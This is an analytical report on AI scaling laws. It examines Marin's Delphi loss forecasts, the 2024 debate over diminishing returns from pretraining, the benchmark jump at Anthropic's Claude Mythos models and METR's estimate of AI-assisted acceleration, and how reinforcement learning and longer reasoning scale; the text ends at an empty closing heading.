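A scaling law can only hold if every model on the curve is about equally well tuned. But the best settings change with model size, and searching for them at full size takes too much compute. Marin therefore needed rules for adjusting each setting as models get larger.

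The learning rate shows how much depends on these rules. Marin starts from a reference run of 2.5 billion tokens and, for a run of T billion tokens, multiplies the learning rate by

(2.5 / T)^0.3

along with other adjustments for the size of the model. For a pilot trained on 7 billion tokens, this correction divides the learning rate by about 1.4. For the 628-billion-token run, it divides it by 5.2. Had the true exponent been 0.2, the pilot's learning rate would have been only about 10% too low, which might easily go unnoticed, while the large run's would have been more than 40% too low.

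The amount of text processed per update also has to grow. One of the pilots at 3 × 10^20 FLOP processed about 131,000 tokens per update, and the large run processed 8.4 million, or 64 times as many. Kaplan and colleagues went wrong partly because they kept the number of tokens per update and the length of the warm-up fixed. In Delphi, the warm-up takes the first 10% of every run and the learning rate falls to zero over the last 20%, so the schedule scales with the length of the run.

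Marin removed the need to tune weight decay, which developers normally use to shrink the parameters slightly at each update. Delphi's optimiser instead keeps each of the network's main weight matrices at its initial overall size, so weight decay is unnecessary.

The project also did 3,737 training runs that varied seven optimiser settings across 24 combinations of model width, batch size and number of tokens. Li and Liu used these runs to test whether the settings that work well in some combinations predict which will work well in another. They fed the results from 23 combinations into a general-purpose statistical program and used it to rank the settings in the remaining one. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.967 with the real ones, where 1 is perfect. The effects of these settings are therefore quite regular, at least within the range tested.

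Earlier attempts had gone less smoothly. Marin tried MuP, an established method for carrying settings from small models to large ones, and judged it "not worth it" compared with the team's own rule of thumb (*Selected Experiment Reports*). For its 32-billion-parameter model, Marin mostly reused the recipe of an 8-billion-parameter one. The recipe largely transferred, but the loss became unstable after about 70,000 updates, and the run went through architectural changes and restarts. Such a run may still produce a good model, but it can't test a scaling law, because its final recipe differs from the one the small models shared.

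### How good is 0.2%?

Most of a model's total loss is a floor that scaling cannot reduce, so the forecast's error should be compared with the part that scaling can reduce. The forecast was very good even by that comparison. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives only a rough estimate, because it was fitted to other models and other text. It puts the loss at about 2.42 for the largest pilot's compute and 2.03 for the large run's, a fall of 0.39. An error of 0.2% is then about 0.004, which is 1% of the fall and 2% of the loss that remains above the floor. Misjudging the compute by about 11% would produce the same error. A forecast of no improvement would have missed by 19%.

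The forecast for the 10^23 run was probably also a little lucky. Li and Liu scored the team's earlier forecasts on all seven large runs and found an average error of 0.018. If they scored the same forecast on the same test text, the error on the 10^23 run was at most 0.006, so the other six must have averaged about 0.02, or 0.7% to 1% of the loss. Those six runs were much closer to the pilots, with extrapolation factors of 3 and 33. A method that misses by nearly 1% at short range can't be relied on to come within 0.2% at long range, and I would expect an error of about 1% if the exercise were repeated.

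The 0.2% error is even harder to interpret because results vary by chance between seeds. Li and Liu's best predictor works from a run's settings, so it gives the same prediction for all three runs at a given budget. Its average error was 0.005 for the runs at 10^21 FLOP and 0.006 for those at 10^22, so the three results can differ from one another by at most about 0.015 at the smaller budget and 0.018 at the larger. These are only upper limits, but they allow for seed differences several times larger than the 0.2% error. Marin trained the 10^23 model once, so nobody knows how close a second run would have come to the forecast.

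The forecast also depended on the formula fitted to the pilot runs. When Li and Liu fitted the standard Chinchilla formula to the same 81 runs, its predictions for the seven large runs were off by 0.149 on average, eight times the team's error. Their best predictor, which learns corrections to that formula, had an average error of 0.009. But they built it after the results were known, and its error on the 10^23 run was 0.032, several times the team's. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that equally good fits diverge widely when extended 300-fold on four sets of runs, including Delphi. They add that each point in such a fit usually comes from one run with one seed, and that nobody has worked out how much this randomness changes the fitted law.

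A follow-up project, *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, lets readers see how much the predictions depend on the largest pilots. It trains Delphi models further, fits a scaling law with a floor to their loss on mathematical text, and tests the law at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP. The predictions get worse when readers drop the pilots at 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and the fit breaks down as they remove more of the larger ones.

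### Forecasts of test scores

Marin also forecast scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K, using a two-step method like the one Meta used for Llama 3. For MMLU, the first step predicts the log-probability of the answer options. For HumanEval and GSM8K, where the model writes out an answer, the first step predicts how many bits the model needs per byte of text, another form of loss.

Marin couldn't fit the S-shaped curve for the second step to the Delphi pilots, because their scores stay near chance below about 10^21 FLOP. It fitted the curve to a pool of other models instead, so it relied even more than Meta did on the assumption that different models with the same loss get the same score.

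Marin's model cards give an error for the loss forecast but none for the three test scores. GSM8K was hard to forecast because, as van Adrichem and colleagues found, Delphi models stay at the noise floor on it up to 10^22 FLOP. The standard curves that did badly in their test extrapolated accuracy directly, so their failure isn't evidence against Marin's two-step forecast.

### When the result beats the forecast

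Marin registered its next forecast for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. The model had 129 billion parameters but used only 16 billion for each token, so 10^23 FLOP was enough to train it on about a trillion tokens. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the forecast loss as 2.252. The final loss was lower by under 1%, according to Hall, which puts it between about 2.23 and 2.25.

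A loss below the forecast is good news for whoever paid for the run, but it counts against the fitted curve as much as an equal miss above it. The error was small, at most 3% of the loss above the floor if the floor is 1.5, the value Marin assumed for its later mixture-of-experts models. The result confirms that the recipe kept improving up to this scale, and suggests that the curve was slightly too pessimistic. The forecast was a single number with no margin of error, so it's unclear whether the miss was larger than expected. Praising a team for beating its forecast also rewards setting the forecast too high.

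The comparison with Delphi matters more for spending. Hall reports that the mixture-of-experts recipe was 6.7 times as efficient as Delphi's in theory, and 3.6 times as efficient on the chips that Marin used. Delphi's curve had forecast its own recipe's results to within 0.2%, but within months, anyone using it to estimate the minimum cost of reaching a given loss would have got a figure several times too high. DeepMind's correction of the 2020 advice also made earlier cost estimates too high, but by a smaller factor.

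### A harder test

In August 2026 Marin began training a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, on 18 trillion tokens. The run requires about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, 25 times as much as either earlier run. Open Athena, which hosts Marin, announced a public prediction of the model's final score on Paloma, a benchmark that measures loss on text from many sources, in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026).

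Hall wrote in early September that the run was "lining up with our predictions", but Li and Liu's figures are less favorable. Marin's law, fitted to four smaller runs, also predicts the loss at each stage of training. Over 14 measurements between 4% and 15% of the way through, it was off by 0.058 on average, or about 2.6% of the loss. Li and Liu's own forecast was off by 0.022, but it used five early measurements from the run itself. Without them, its error was 0.079, larger than Marin's. However, the registered forecast was for the final loss, which a law can predict well even if it is wrong about losses early in training.

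Pretraining finished on 5 November. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that during the run the team updated the data mix, moved to a second phase of data, and lengthened the training passages from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 65,000. Some of this may have been planned from the start. But any change that the four smaller runs did not share makes it harder to tell an error in the scaling law from the effect of the change.

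### What registration has to pin down

Publicly dating a forecast stops the forecaster from picking the best of several attempts afterwards, but it leaves other choices open, such as how to score the forecast. Li and Liu disclose that they froze their forecast of the 535-billion-parameter run on 25 August, five hours before the next measurement, but settled the scoring rules only after two results had arrived. By "pre-registration" they mean a timestamp in a version-controlled file, not a deposit with an independent registry. Marin's predictions for the run are on its public GitHub page, but Marin gave no range with its scaling law.

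A stricter registration would name the test text, the planned changes to the recipe, the scoring rule and an expected range for the result, narrow enough that the forecast could fail. Li and Liu did publish a range, meant to hold 90% of results, and all 14 early measurements fell inside it. But their range for the final loss, 1.85 to 2.46, was so wide that it covered almost any plausible outcome.

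Dating a forecast does not by itself prevent selective reporting, but Marin's logs are also open, so anyone can look through the project's experiments for ones that went badly. Only two forecasts have been completed so far, both at 10^23 FLOP, and they came within 0.2% and 1% of the actual results.

Both runs were small by commercial standards, using about a third of GPT-3's compute and roughly a thousandth of what the largest runs had probably reached by 2025. Even the 535-billion-parameter run falls short of that level by a factor of 40. Delphi learned mainly from English web text and had no training beyond pretraining. Marin describes it as a research artifact rather than a product.

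## From GPT-4.5 to Claude Mythos: did larger pretraining stop paying off?

Marin's public forecasts stop far below the scale at which the leading companies work. At that scale, outsiders have had to rely on product releases, leaks and company statements to judge whether larger pretraining is still worthwhile. This evidence seemed to show in late 2024 that gains from scaling had stalled, and in the spring of 2026 that progress had suddenly accelerated.

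### The reports of November 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported doubts at OpenAI about an unreleased model called Orion, which had failed to meet expectations in internal tests. Days later, according to TIME, Reuters and Bloomberg reported diminishing returns at leading developers. Together, the three reports described problems with the next models at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Ilya Sutskever, who had been one of the strongest believers in scaling as OpenAI's chief scientist, told Reuters that the 2010s had been "the age of scaling" and that the field had returned to an age of discovery. He had since left OpenAI to start Safe Superintelligence, which had less money and computing power than its rivals and stood to gain if scale mattered less. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor add in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that he had the opposite incentive at OpenAI, which needed to raise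 money. In the Reuters interview, though, he also said that it mattered more than ever to scale "the right thing".

Other insiders denied that anything had changed. An Anthropic spokesperson told TIME that the company had seen no sign of deviations from scaling laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast that people had raised objections at every stage of scaling, and that scaling would probably continue. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that "there is no wall" in reply to Gary Marcus, a critic who had warned of a wall since 2022 and now thought the industry had reached it.

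These statements conflict less than they appear to, because the spokesperson was talking about a fitted law and the leaks were about people's hopes. Jaime Sevilla, director of the research group Epoch AI, had spoken to staff at OpenAI and Anthropic and thought their expectations had been extremely high. They had expected AI to be able to write a PhD thesis by then. No loss curve had predicted that, so a model could match its predicted loss exactly and still disappoint them.

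Sevilla also pointed out that GPT-4 had used roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3 and had arrived 33 months after it. Another 100-fold increase would need up to a million training chips, more than any known cluster had, so as of November 2024 nobody had yet tried one.

### Three ways for a large run to disappoint

A large pretraining run may disappoint because the scaling law failed and the loss came out well above the forecast. The law may instead have held, but with a gain too small to justify the cost. Or the run may have had engineering or data problems, which are little evidence against the law. The difference matters to an investor because only the last kind of problem is likely to go away with better execution of the same plan.

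Narayanan and colleagues were sure that several companies had trained larger models without releasing them, but thought it too early to declare scaling dead. Training might have failed to converge, or hardware spread over several data centres might have kept breaking down. Or the models might have been only slightly better than GPT-4, and the developers might have shelved them or spent months trying to improve them. Such a small improvement could occur whether or not the scaling law held. Checking whether it held requires the predicted loss, which no company had published.

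By the corrected Chinchilla formula, developers should have expected a much smaller gain from the step after GPT-4, which increased compute tenfold, than from the step before it, which increased compute 100-fold. With the best split between model size and amount of training text, a 100-fold increase in compute removes about 56% of the excess loss. A further tenfold increase removes a third of what is left, which in absolute terms is only about a quarter of the earlier reduction.

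A shortage of text reduces the gain further. Both Marcus and Narayanan and colleagues suspected such a shortage, since models of GPT-4's class had already used most of the readily available text. If a developer starts from the best split and puts all its extra compute into a larger model trained on the same amount of text, ten times the compute removes 28% of the excess loss rather than 34%, and 100 times removes 41% rather than 56%. About half of the original excess remains however large the model grows. This slowdown would look like a break in a curve fitted to compute alone, but the two-variable law predicts it.

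### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 and called it its largest model so far, but did not publish its training compute. In the recorded conversation about its pretraining, the team said it had aimed for and reached ten times GPT-4's effective compute. Effective compute counts better methods as if they were extra computation, so the raw increase may have been less than tenfold. The team described predictable loss as a defining feature of the GPT approach and did not report any break in that predictability, though it learned during the run that some ingredients scaled poorly. OpenAI did not release the forecast or the size of any miss.

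GPT-4.5 did better than its predecessor, GPT-4o, which was then the standard model in ChatGPT. But o3-mini, a cheaper model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, did better still on hard problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 53.6%, GPT-4.5 scored 71.4% and o3-mini scored 79.7%. On AIME, a mathematics competition, their scores were 9.3%, 36.7% and 87.3%. Altman had warned users not to expect outstanding benchmark results from GPT-4.5.

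GPT-4.5 cost developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it would end developers' access on 14 July. It recommended GPT-4.1, which it said performed as well or better on many tasks at a much lower cost.

On this evidence, GPT-4.5 probably came out near its predicted loss but cost too much for what it added. The losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 are also weak evidence that the scaling law had not broken. They kept falling after GPT-4, but OpenAI didn't publish the compute figures needed to tell whether they fell at the predicted rate.

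Llama 4 Behemoth, Meta's largest model of that period, is even harder to interpret. Meta previewed the model, which had nearly two trillion parameters, in April 2025 while it was still in training, and then never released it. Without a final loss or a finished model to test, outsiders can't tell whether the scaling law failed, the model wasn't worth its cost, or the training run went wrong.

### The jump in April 2026

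Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a striking improvement over Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, released two months earlier.

To measure the leap, Anthropic adapted an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method from exam design, to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability on the same scale, so two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Claude Sonnet 3.5, from June 2024, anchors the scale at 130. Mowshowitz estimates in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that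 a five-point rise roughly doubles a model's chance of success at a given task, though that can only hold for tasks the model usually fails.

Anthropic plotted the scores of its best models against their dates, fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divided the later slope by the earlier. The ratio depended heavily on where the later line began, ranging from 1.86 to 4.3 across three starting points. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) reports that the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the later line starts with Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it starts with Opus 4.6.

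The higher figure is weakly supported because a line that starts at Opus 4.6 includes only one newer model. Its slope depends as much on that model's release date as on its score. A gain of eight points equals 48 points a year if it took two months, but 32 if it took three. The score was also uncertain because most of the benchmarks had become too easy to measure the new model precisely. A different but equally reasonable set of benchmarks could have raised or lowered it. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the steeper trend would continue.

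Nine days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and conceded that it trailed Mythos Preview (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026). The trend line through Anthropic's models up to Opus 4.6 rose by about 13.6 points a year. Anthropic extended that line and found Opus 4.7 about 1.0 point above it and Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above it. Mythos Preview was therefore about five months ahead of the trend, while Opus 4.7 was on it, within the margin of error.

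The jump also looks smaller from outside Anthropic. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that outsiders who estimated Mythos Preview's score on Epoch AI's public index put it on the existing trend. The model could therefore be a large advance for Anthropic while still being in line with the industry's trend. That trend was already fast. Epoch AI dates its start to early 2024, so by this measure progress sped up in the same year that people said it had hit a wall. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

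### More pretraining, better methods or help from AI

Anthropic has not published Mythos Preview's training compute. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt speculated that it was around 10^27 FLOP, based on the company's overall supply of computing power. He also thought that larger or better pretraining accounted for much of the gain. If his estimate and the outside estimates for GPT-4 are right, Mythos Preview used about 50 times GPT-4's compute. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, that increase would halve the excess loss even without better methods. It would also be close to the kind of increase that Sevilla said nobody had yet made.

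But high compute does not by itself explain why a model scores above a trend. Anthropic's compute had already been growing, and the old trend line included the benefit of that growth. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that 10^27 FLOP is about what Epoch AI's long-run trend in training compute would predict for that date. Extra pretraining can explain the jump only if Anthropic increased the size of its best model by more than usual. In leaked information, Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier of models larger than the Opus tier, which suggests that Anthropic did so.

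Opus 4.7 was released nine days after Mythos Preview and scored on the trend line. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took this as evidence that Mythos Preview owed its lead to its size, since better methods that worked on models of every size should have improved Opus 4.7 too. But Opus 4.7 may have been built on pretraining that predated the new methods. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was the first Opus model to score above the trend, level with the best Mythos model of the time. Whatever lifted Mythos Preview had therefore reached the smaller Opus tier within four months. New methods, or training the smaller model on the larger one's output, explain this more easily than size alone.

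Anthropic attributed the advances to human research. It interviewed the people involved, who said they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive. The advances may have been ways to make pretraining work better at a larger scale, so crediting human research doesn't rule out a role for pretraining.

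Anthropic gave other reasons to doubt that AI had caused the jump. Mythos Preview could not have sped up its own development, so any help must have come from weaker models. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but research also needs compute to test ideas, and Anthropic calculated that overall progress would less than double. Doubling it would take a productivity gain about ten times larger, the company said. Greenblatt was less sure that a fourfold gain fell so far short, and estimated that it would speed up progress by about 1.75 times. Anthropic had also investigated several early claims that the model had made a major discovery on its own, and found that each contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed.

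For April 2026, the most likely explanation is a larger model combined with better methods. How much each contributed is unknown, and only Anthropic could work it out.

### A single step or a steeper slope

If the jump came from a one-time move to a larger tier of model, later models should improve at the old pace from a higher starting point, whereas if research had permanently sped up, they should keep pulling further above the old line. The two explanations were hard to tell apart in April, because a doubling of the pace from October 2025 would have put a model 6.8 points above the old line by then, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. By September, the same doubling would have widened the gap to about 12.5 points.

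| Model | Released in 2026 | Score, with 95% interval | How Anthropic read the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | 158.9 (156.2 to 162.8) | steeper, and may not last |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4) | old pace, shifted up |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 162.1 (158.0 to 167.3) | no further change, but not conclusive |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 162.0 (158.2 to 169.0) | a one-time jump |
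| Mythos 5.2 | November | | a lasting change of slope |

The releases up to September suggested that scores had jumped once and then resumed their old pace of improvement. Mythos 5 scored 2.4 points more than Mythos Preview after nine weeks, or about 14 points a year, almost exactly the old pace. Anthropic took this as evidence against the kind of acceleration in which each model helps to build a better successor. In September it found that Mythos 5.1 was above the old trend line by about the same margin as the other recent models, and concluded that Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump.

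The measurements were barely precise enough to support such a firm reading. The intervals extend 2.7 to 7 points from the scores, while Mythos 5 was 2.4 points ahead of Mythos Preview, so that step was also consistent with twice the old pace. Anthropic recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models, and the September recalculation lowered Opus 5 from 162.1 to 160.7. That 1.4-point drop is larger than the gap between Opus 5 and either the Mythos model released before it or the one released after it.

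In November Anthropic reversed its interpretation of the scores. It reported in the Mythos 5.2 card, which Mowshowitz quotes, that a change of slope now fits them better than a one-time jump. It estimated the new pace at 1.88 times the old one, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.28.

A few days earlier METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR found scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR had seen scores for models that Anthropic had not released, and these pointed to a faster pace rather than a single step. With public models alone, Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it was reasonable to see one step at Mythos Preview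 and an otherwise unchanged pace.

CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI but warned that this figure was uncertain. This is compatible with what Anthropic wrote in April, because METR was describing October and AI systems had improved a great deal in between. Larger pretraining may still have caused much of the original jump. Even if compute grew no faster than before, its growth still mattered, because progress would presumably have slowed without it.

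METR's estimate also has weaknesses. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. It also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. Given these doubts, METR put the true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the removal makes the work harder to check but argued that explaining the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

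### Calling a wall from one generation

Neither episode tested a scaling law directly. Anthropic's index, for example, plots benchmark scores against calendar dates, but model size, methods and later training also change over time. A model can fall below a trend over time because its developer waited too long for chips, or rise above it because the developer skipped a size, even if its loss is exactly what the scaling law predicted.

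A single release is also weak evidence of what a company has in its laboratory. In 2024 the public could not see the large models that had disappointed their makers, and in 2026 it could not see the ones that had exceeded the trend. People who judged progress by released models therefore learned late about both the trouble and the acceleration.

Those who announced a wall in 2024 were wrong about progress, which continued and by several measures sped up. They had a better case about the economics of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI stopped selling to developers eight months after Altman's denial. Mythos Preview doesn't prove that pretraining alone had started to improve models again, because Anthropic credits research that it won't describe. Both arguments would be much easier to settle if OpenAI and Anthropic had published a loss forecast, the training compute and the final loss for these models. Neither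 company published all three.

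## Reasoning models: new curves with a shorter record

When larger pretraining runs seemed to disappoint in late 2024, developers already had two other ways to use compute. They could train a pretrained model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving tasks, and they could let it write out more of its working before answering. The resulting reasoning models improved quickly at mathematics and programming. But their scaling curves are newer than those for pretraining, and nobody seems to have tested one over a range of compute nearly as wide as that between OpenAI's pilot runs and GPT-4.

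### Checkable answers and longer thinking

This kind of reinforcement learning uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics question with a known result or a coding task with tests. In the experiments reported in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), the model made 16 attempts at each problem. Each attempt consisted of a long passage of working, usually called thinking, followed by an answer, which earned a reward of +1 if right and −1 if wrong. The training algorithm then made the attempts that beat the average for that problem more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 attempts succeeded, or all failed, the model learned nothing from the problem.

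At first, reinforcement learning used far less compute than pretraining. Khatri and colleagues put it at 3.75% of pretraining compute for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

A model can think longer, with no change to its parameters, by writing more tokens before answering or by making many attempts and picking one. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1, the company's first reasoning model, scored 74% on the AIME mathematics competition with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised the score to 83%, and using a trained scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. The developer pays for this extra thinking every time someone uses the model, whereas it pays for training only once.

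### The o1 charts

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 with two charts of its AIME score, one against the compute used in reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used for thinking. The points rose in roughly straight lines, and OpenAI wrote that performance "smoothly improves" with both kinds of compute.

The horizontal axes were logarithmic, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the compute again. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, criticised this kind of chart in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, because a line that looks like steady progress also shows compute rising exponentially. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, gave no formula or forecast, and didn't disclose how much compute o1 had used. A later version of the charts added relative numbers, which show that each chart covers about a hundredfold range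 of compute.

Outsiders had to work out what the training axis measured. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* concludes that a similar chart for o1 and its successor, o3, counts only the reasoning stage, because otherwise OpenAI would have had to build many versions of o1 with barely finished pretraining.

A straight line on such a chart can't continue for long, because no score can exceed 100%. On the o3 chart, the score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, or about 15 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, another tenfold increase would take the score past 100%.

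### An S-curve for reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues, who did the work at Meta, fitted a curve with a ceiling:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed on problems held out of training, and C is the compute used in reinforcement learning. R₀ is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve describes one model trained on one set of problems.

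The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). Most experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model and a public collection of mathematics problems, with 1,000 held out for testing. In the largest run, the group fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. The fitted curve had a ceiling of 64.5%, and the actual curve levelled off near 65%. Three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings that varied by up to 1.5 points, so the group adopted an error margin of 2 points. A larger model also followed its curve to 45,000 GPU-hours, after a fit to the first 16,000.

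A power law fitted to the same part of the largest run did far worse. It implied that the model would eventually solve every problem, a ceiling of 100%. When the group left out the first 5,000 GPU-hours instead of the first 1,500, that ceiling dropped to 74%, while the S-curve's stayed at 64.5%. The comparison somewhat favors the S-curve, because the fitting program considered only ceilings between 45% and 80% for it.

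The forecast was also easier than the size of the run suggests. With the published values of M (10,909 GPU-hours) and B (1.70), the model had made 93% of its total gain by the halfway point, and the curve predicted 98% by the end. The second half could add at most about 3 points, so a forecaster who expected no further improvement would have been off by little more than the 2-point margin. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) makes the related objection that nobody can identify the ceiling reliably until a very long run has begun to level off.

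The curve also applies only to training that remains stable. The group's starting recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a recipe modelled on DeepSeek's after about 6,000. In both cases, more and more of the model's answers were running past the length limit.

### Why a ceiling changes the advice

Near its ceiling, the S-curve becomes a power law with a limit, much like the pretraining law with its loss floor. In practice, the two differ mostly in their exponents. With an exponent of 1.70, multiplying compute by 1.5 halves the remaining gap to the ceiling, and multiplying it by ten removes 98% of the gap. In pretraining, with an exponent of 0.15, ten times the compute removes only 29% of the excess loss. Pretraining therefore keeps giving small gains for as long as a developer can pay for more compute, while a reinforcement learning run soon has little left to gain. A recipe with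 a higher ceiling is then more useful than extra compute.

| Recipe | Fitted ceiling | GPU-hours to half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 61.0% | 2,500 |
| Longer answers allowed | 64.5% | 11,300 |
| More attempts per update | 64.5% | 10,900 |
| Larger model | 71.0% | 4,200 |

The second and third recipes start slowly and end higher. At 5,000 GPU-hours, the standard recipe has made 79% of its total gain and the one with longer answers only 18%, so a developer comparing them at that point would choose the wrong one. Khatri and colleagues recommend raising the ceiling before improving efficiency. Some small changes raise the ceiling. In one early experiment, calculating the model's final layer with higher numerical precision lifted it from 52% to 61%, though this made little difference once combined with the group's other improvements.

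The last row of the table suggests that pretraining still matters, since the larger model outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* likewise found that a model's pretraining loss strongly predicts its score after a fixed amount of reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss predicts that score better than it predicts the score just before reinforcement learning, so testing a model before that stage may understate the benefit of lower loss.

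### Ord's exchange rate

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (late 2025) used OpenAI's charts to compare the gains from longer thinking with those from more reinforcement learning. On the o1 charts, 100 times as much thinking raised the AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The reinforcement learning line is about half as steep, so the same improvement takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. By this estimate, 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning raises the score about as much as 100 times as much thinking.

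Ord found the same rate elsewhere. The o3 training curve has the predicted slope, and o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens after ten times as much reinforcement learning. GPT-5 in turn needed about a third of o3's tokens on two other benchmarks, and Ord noted only that another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would fit the pattern. This comparison adds little evidence, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received.

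Ord also argues that most of the improvement in reasoning models comes from longer answers. Part of his evidence is a comparison of Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier Anthropic model he believes it was built on. With answers of equal length, Sonnet 3.7 did only somewhat better. Most of its advantage came from answers about 30 times longer, which the earlier model couldn't use productively.

The cost of scaling up reinforcement learning depends on how much compute a developer already uses for it. If reinforcement learning takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only 9%. If the two are equal, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought that xAI had reached the point of equal compute with Grok 4 in July 2025 and that other leading developers were close. By his rough estimate, a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take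 a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning, which nobody could afford. Further gains would then have to come mainly from longer reasoning, which customers would pay for each time they asked a question.

### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but calls the evidence for the exchange rate thin. Ord measured slopes from a few points on charts whose original axes had no numbers. The slope also depends on the algorithm. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best recipe improved more than twice as steeply as an older one on comparable tests, though at much smaller scales than o1 or o3. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of total costs.

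Epoch AI's other objection is that reasoning gets cheaper over time. A developer can have a strong model work through problems at length, then train a smaller model on that reasoning to reach similar answers at lower cost. Better software, better chips and more concise reasoning cut the cost further. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. The price per token was higher in December, so the cost fell only about threefold. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of a given ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, but warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models trained on stronger models' reasoning.

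Cheaper copies of an existing ability are a good answer to the claim that high costs will persist, but they don't show how much compute the next ability will take.

Commenters on *How well does RL scale?*, a forum version of the essay, challenged the comparison. They argued that longer thinking helps a model only up to a limit, which reinforcement learning raises. Extra thinking can therefore replace training only on tasks that both the older and newer models can do. Ord replied that the benefit of this training still comes mostly through longer answers, so developers must pay for both. The two positions are largely compatible. One commenter expected customers to pay more for longer and more valuable tasks, while Ord doubted that most consumers would pay much more than $10 a day.

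Another commenter pointed out that low efficiency alone doesn't explain the shallow slope. Ord had attributed the slope to how little information reinforcement learning gives the model per unit of compute, since a whole attempt may receive a single score. But if reinforcement learning were 10,000 times less efficient throughout training, the line on a logarithmic chart would shift to the right and keep its slope. The line flattens only if efficiency falls as training goes on.

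Answers that lengthen during training could have that effect. The answers of DeepSeek's R1 grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. If progress depends on the logarithm of the number of steps, this halves the slope of progress against the logarithm of compute. Ord agreed that the original explanation was incomplete and that longer answers might account for much of the effect.

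The commenter guessed that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute, rather than Ord's figure of a million times. But for a developer that already uses equal compute for both, even the lower figure would multiply total training compute by about 500.

### Results from 2026

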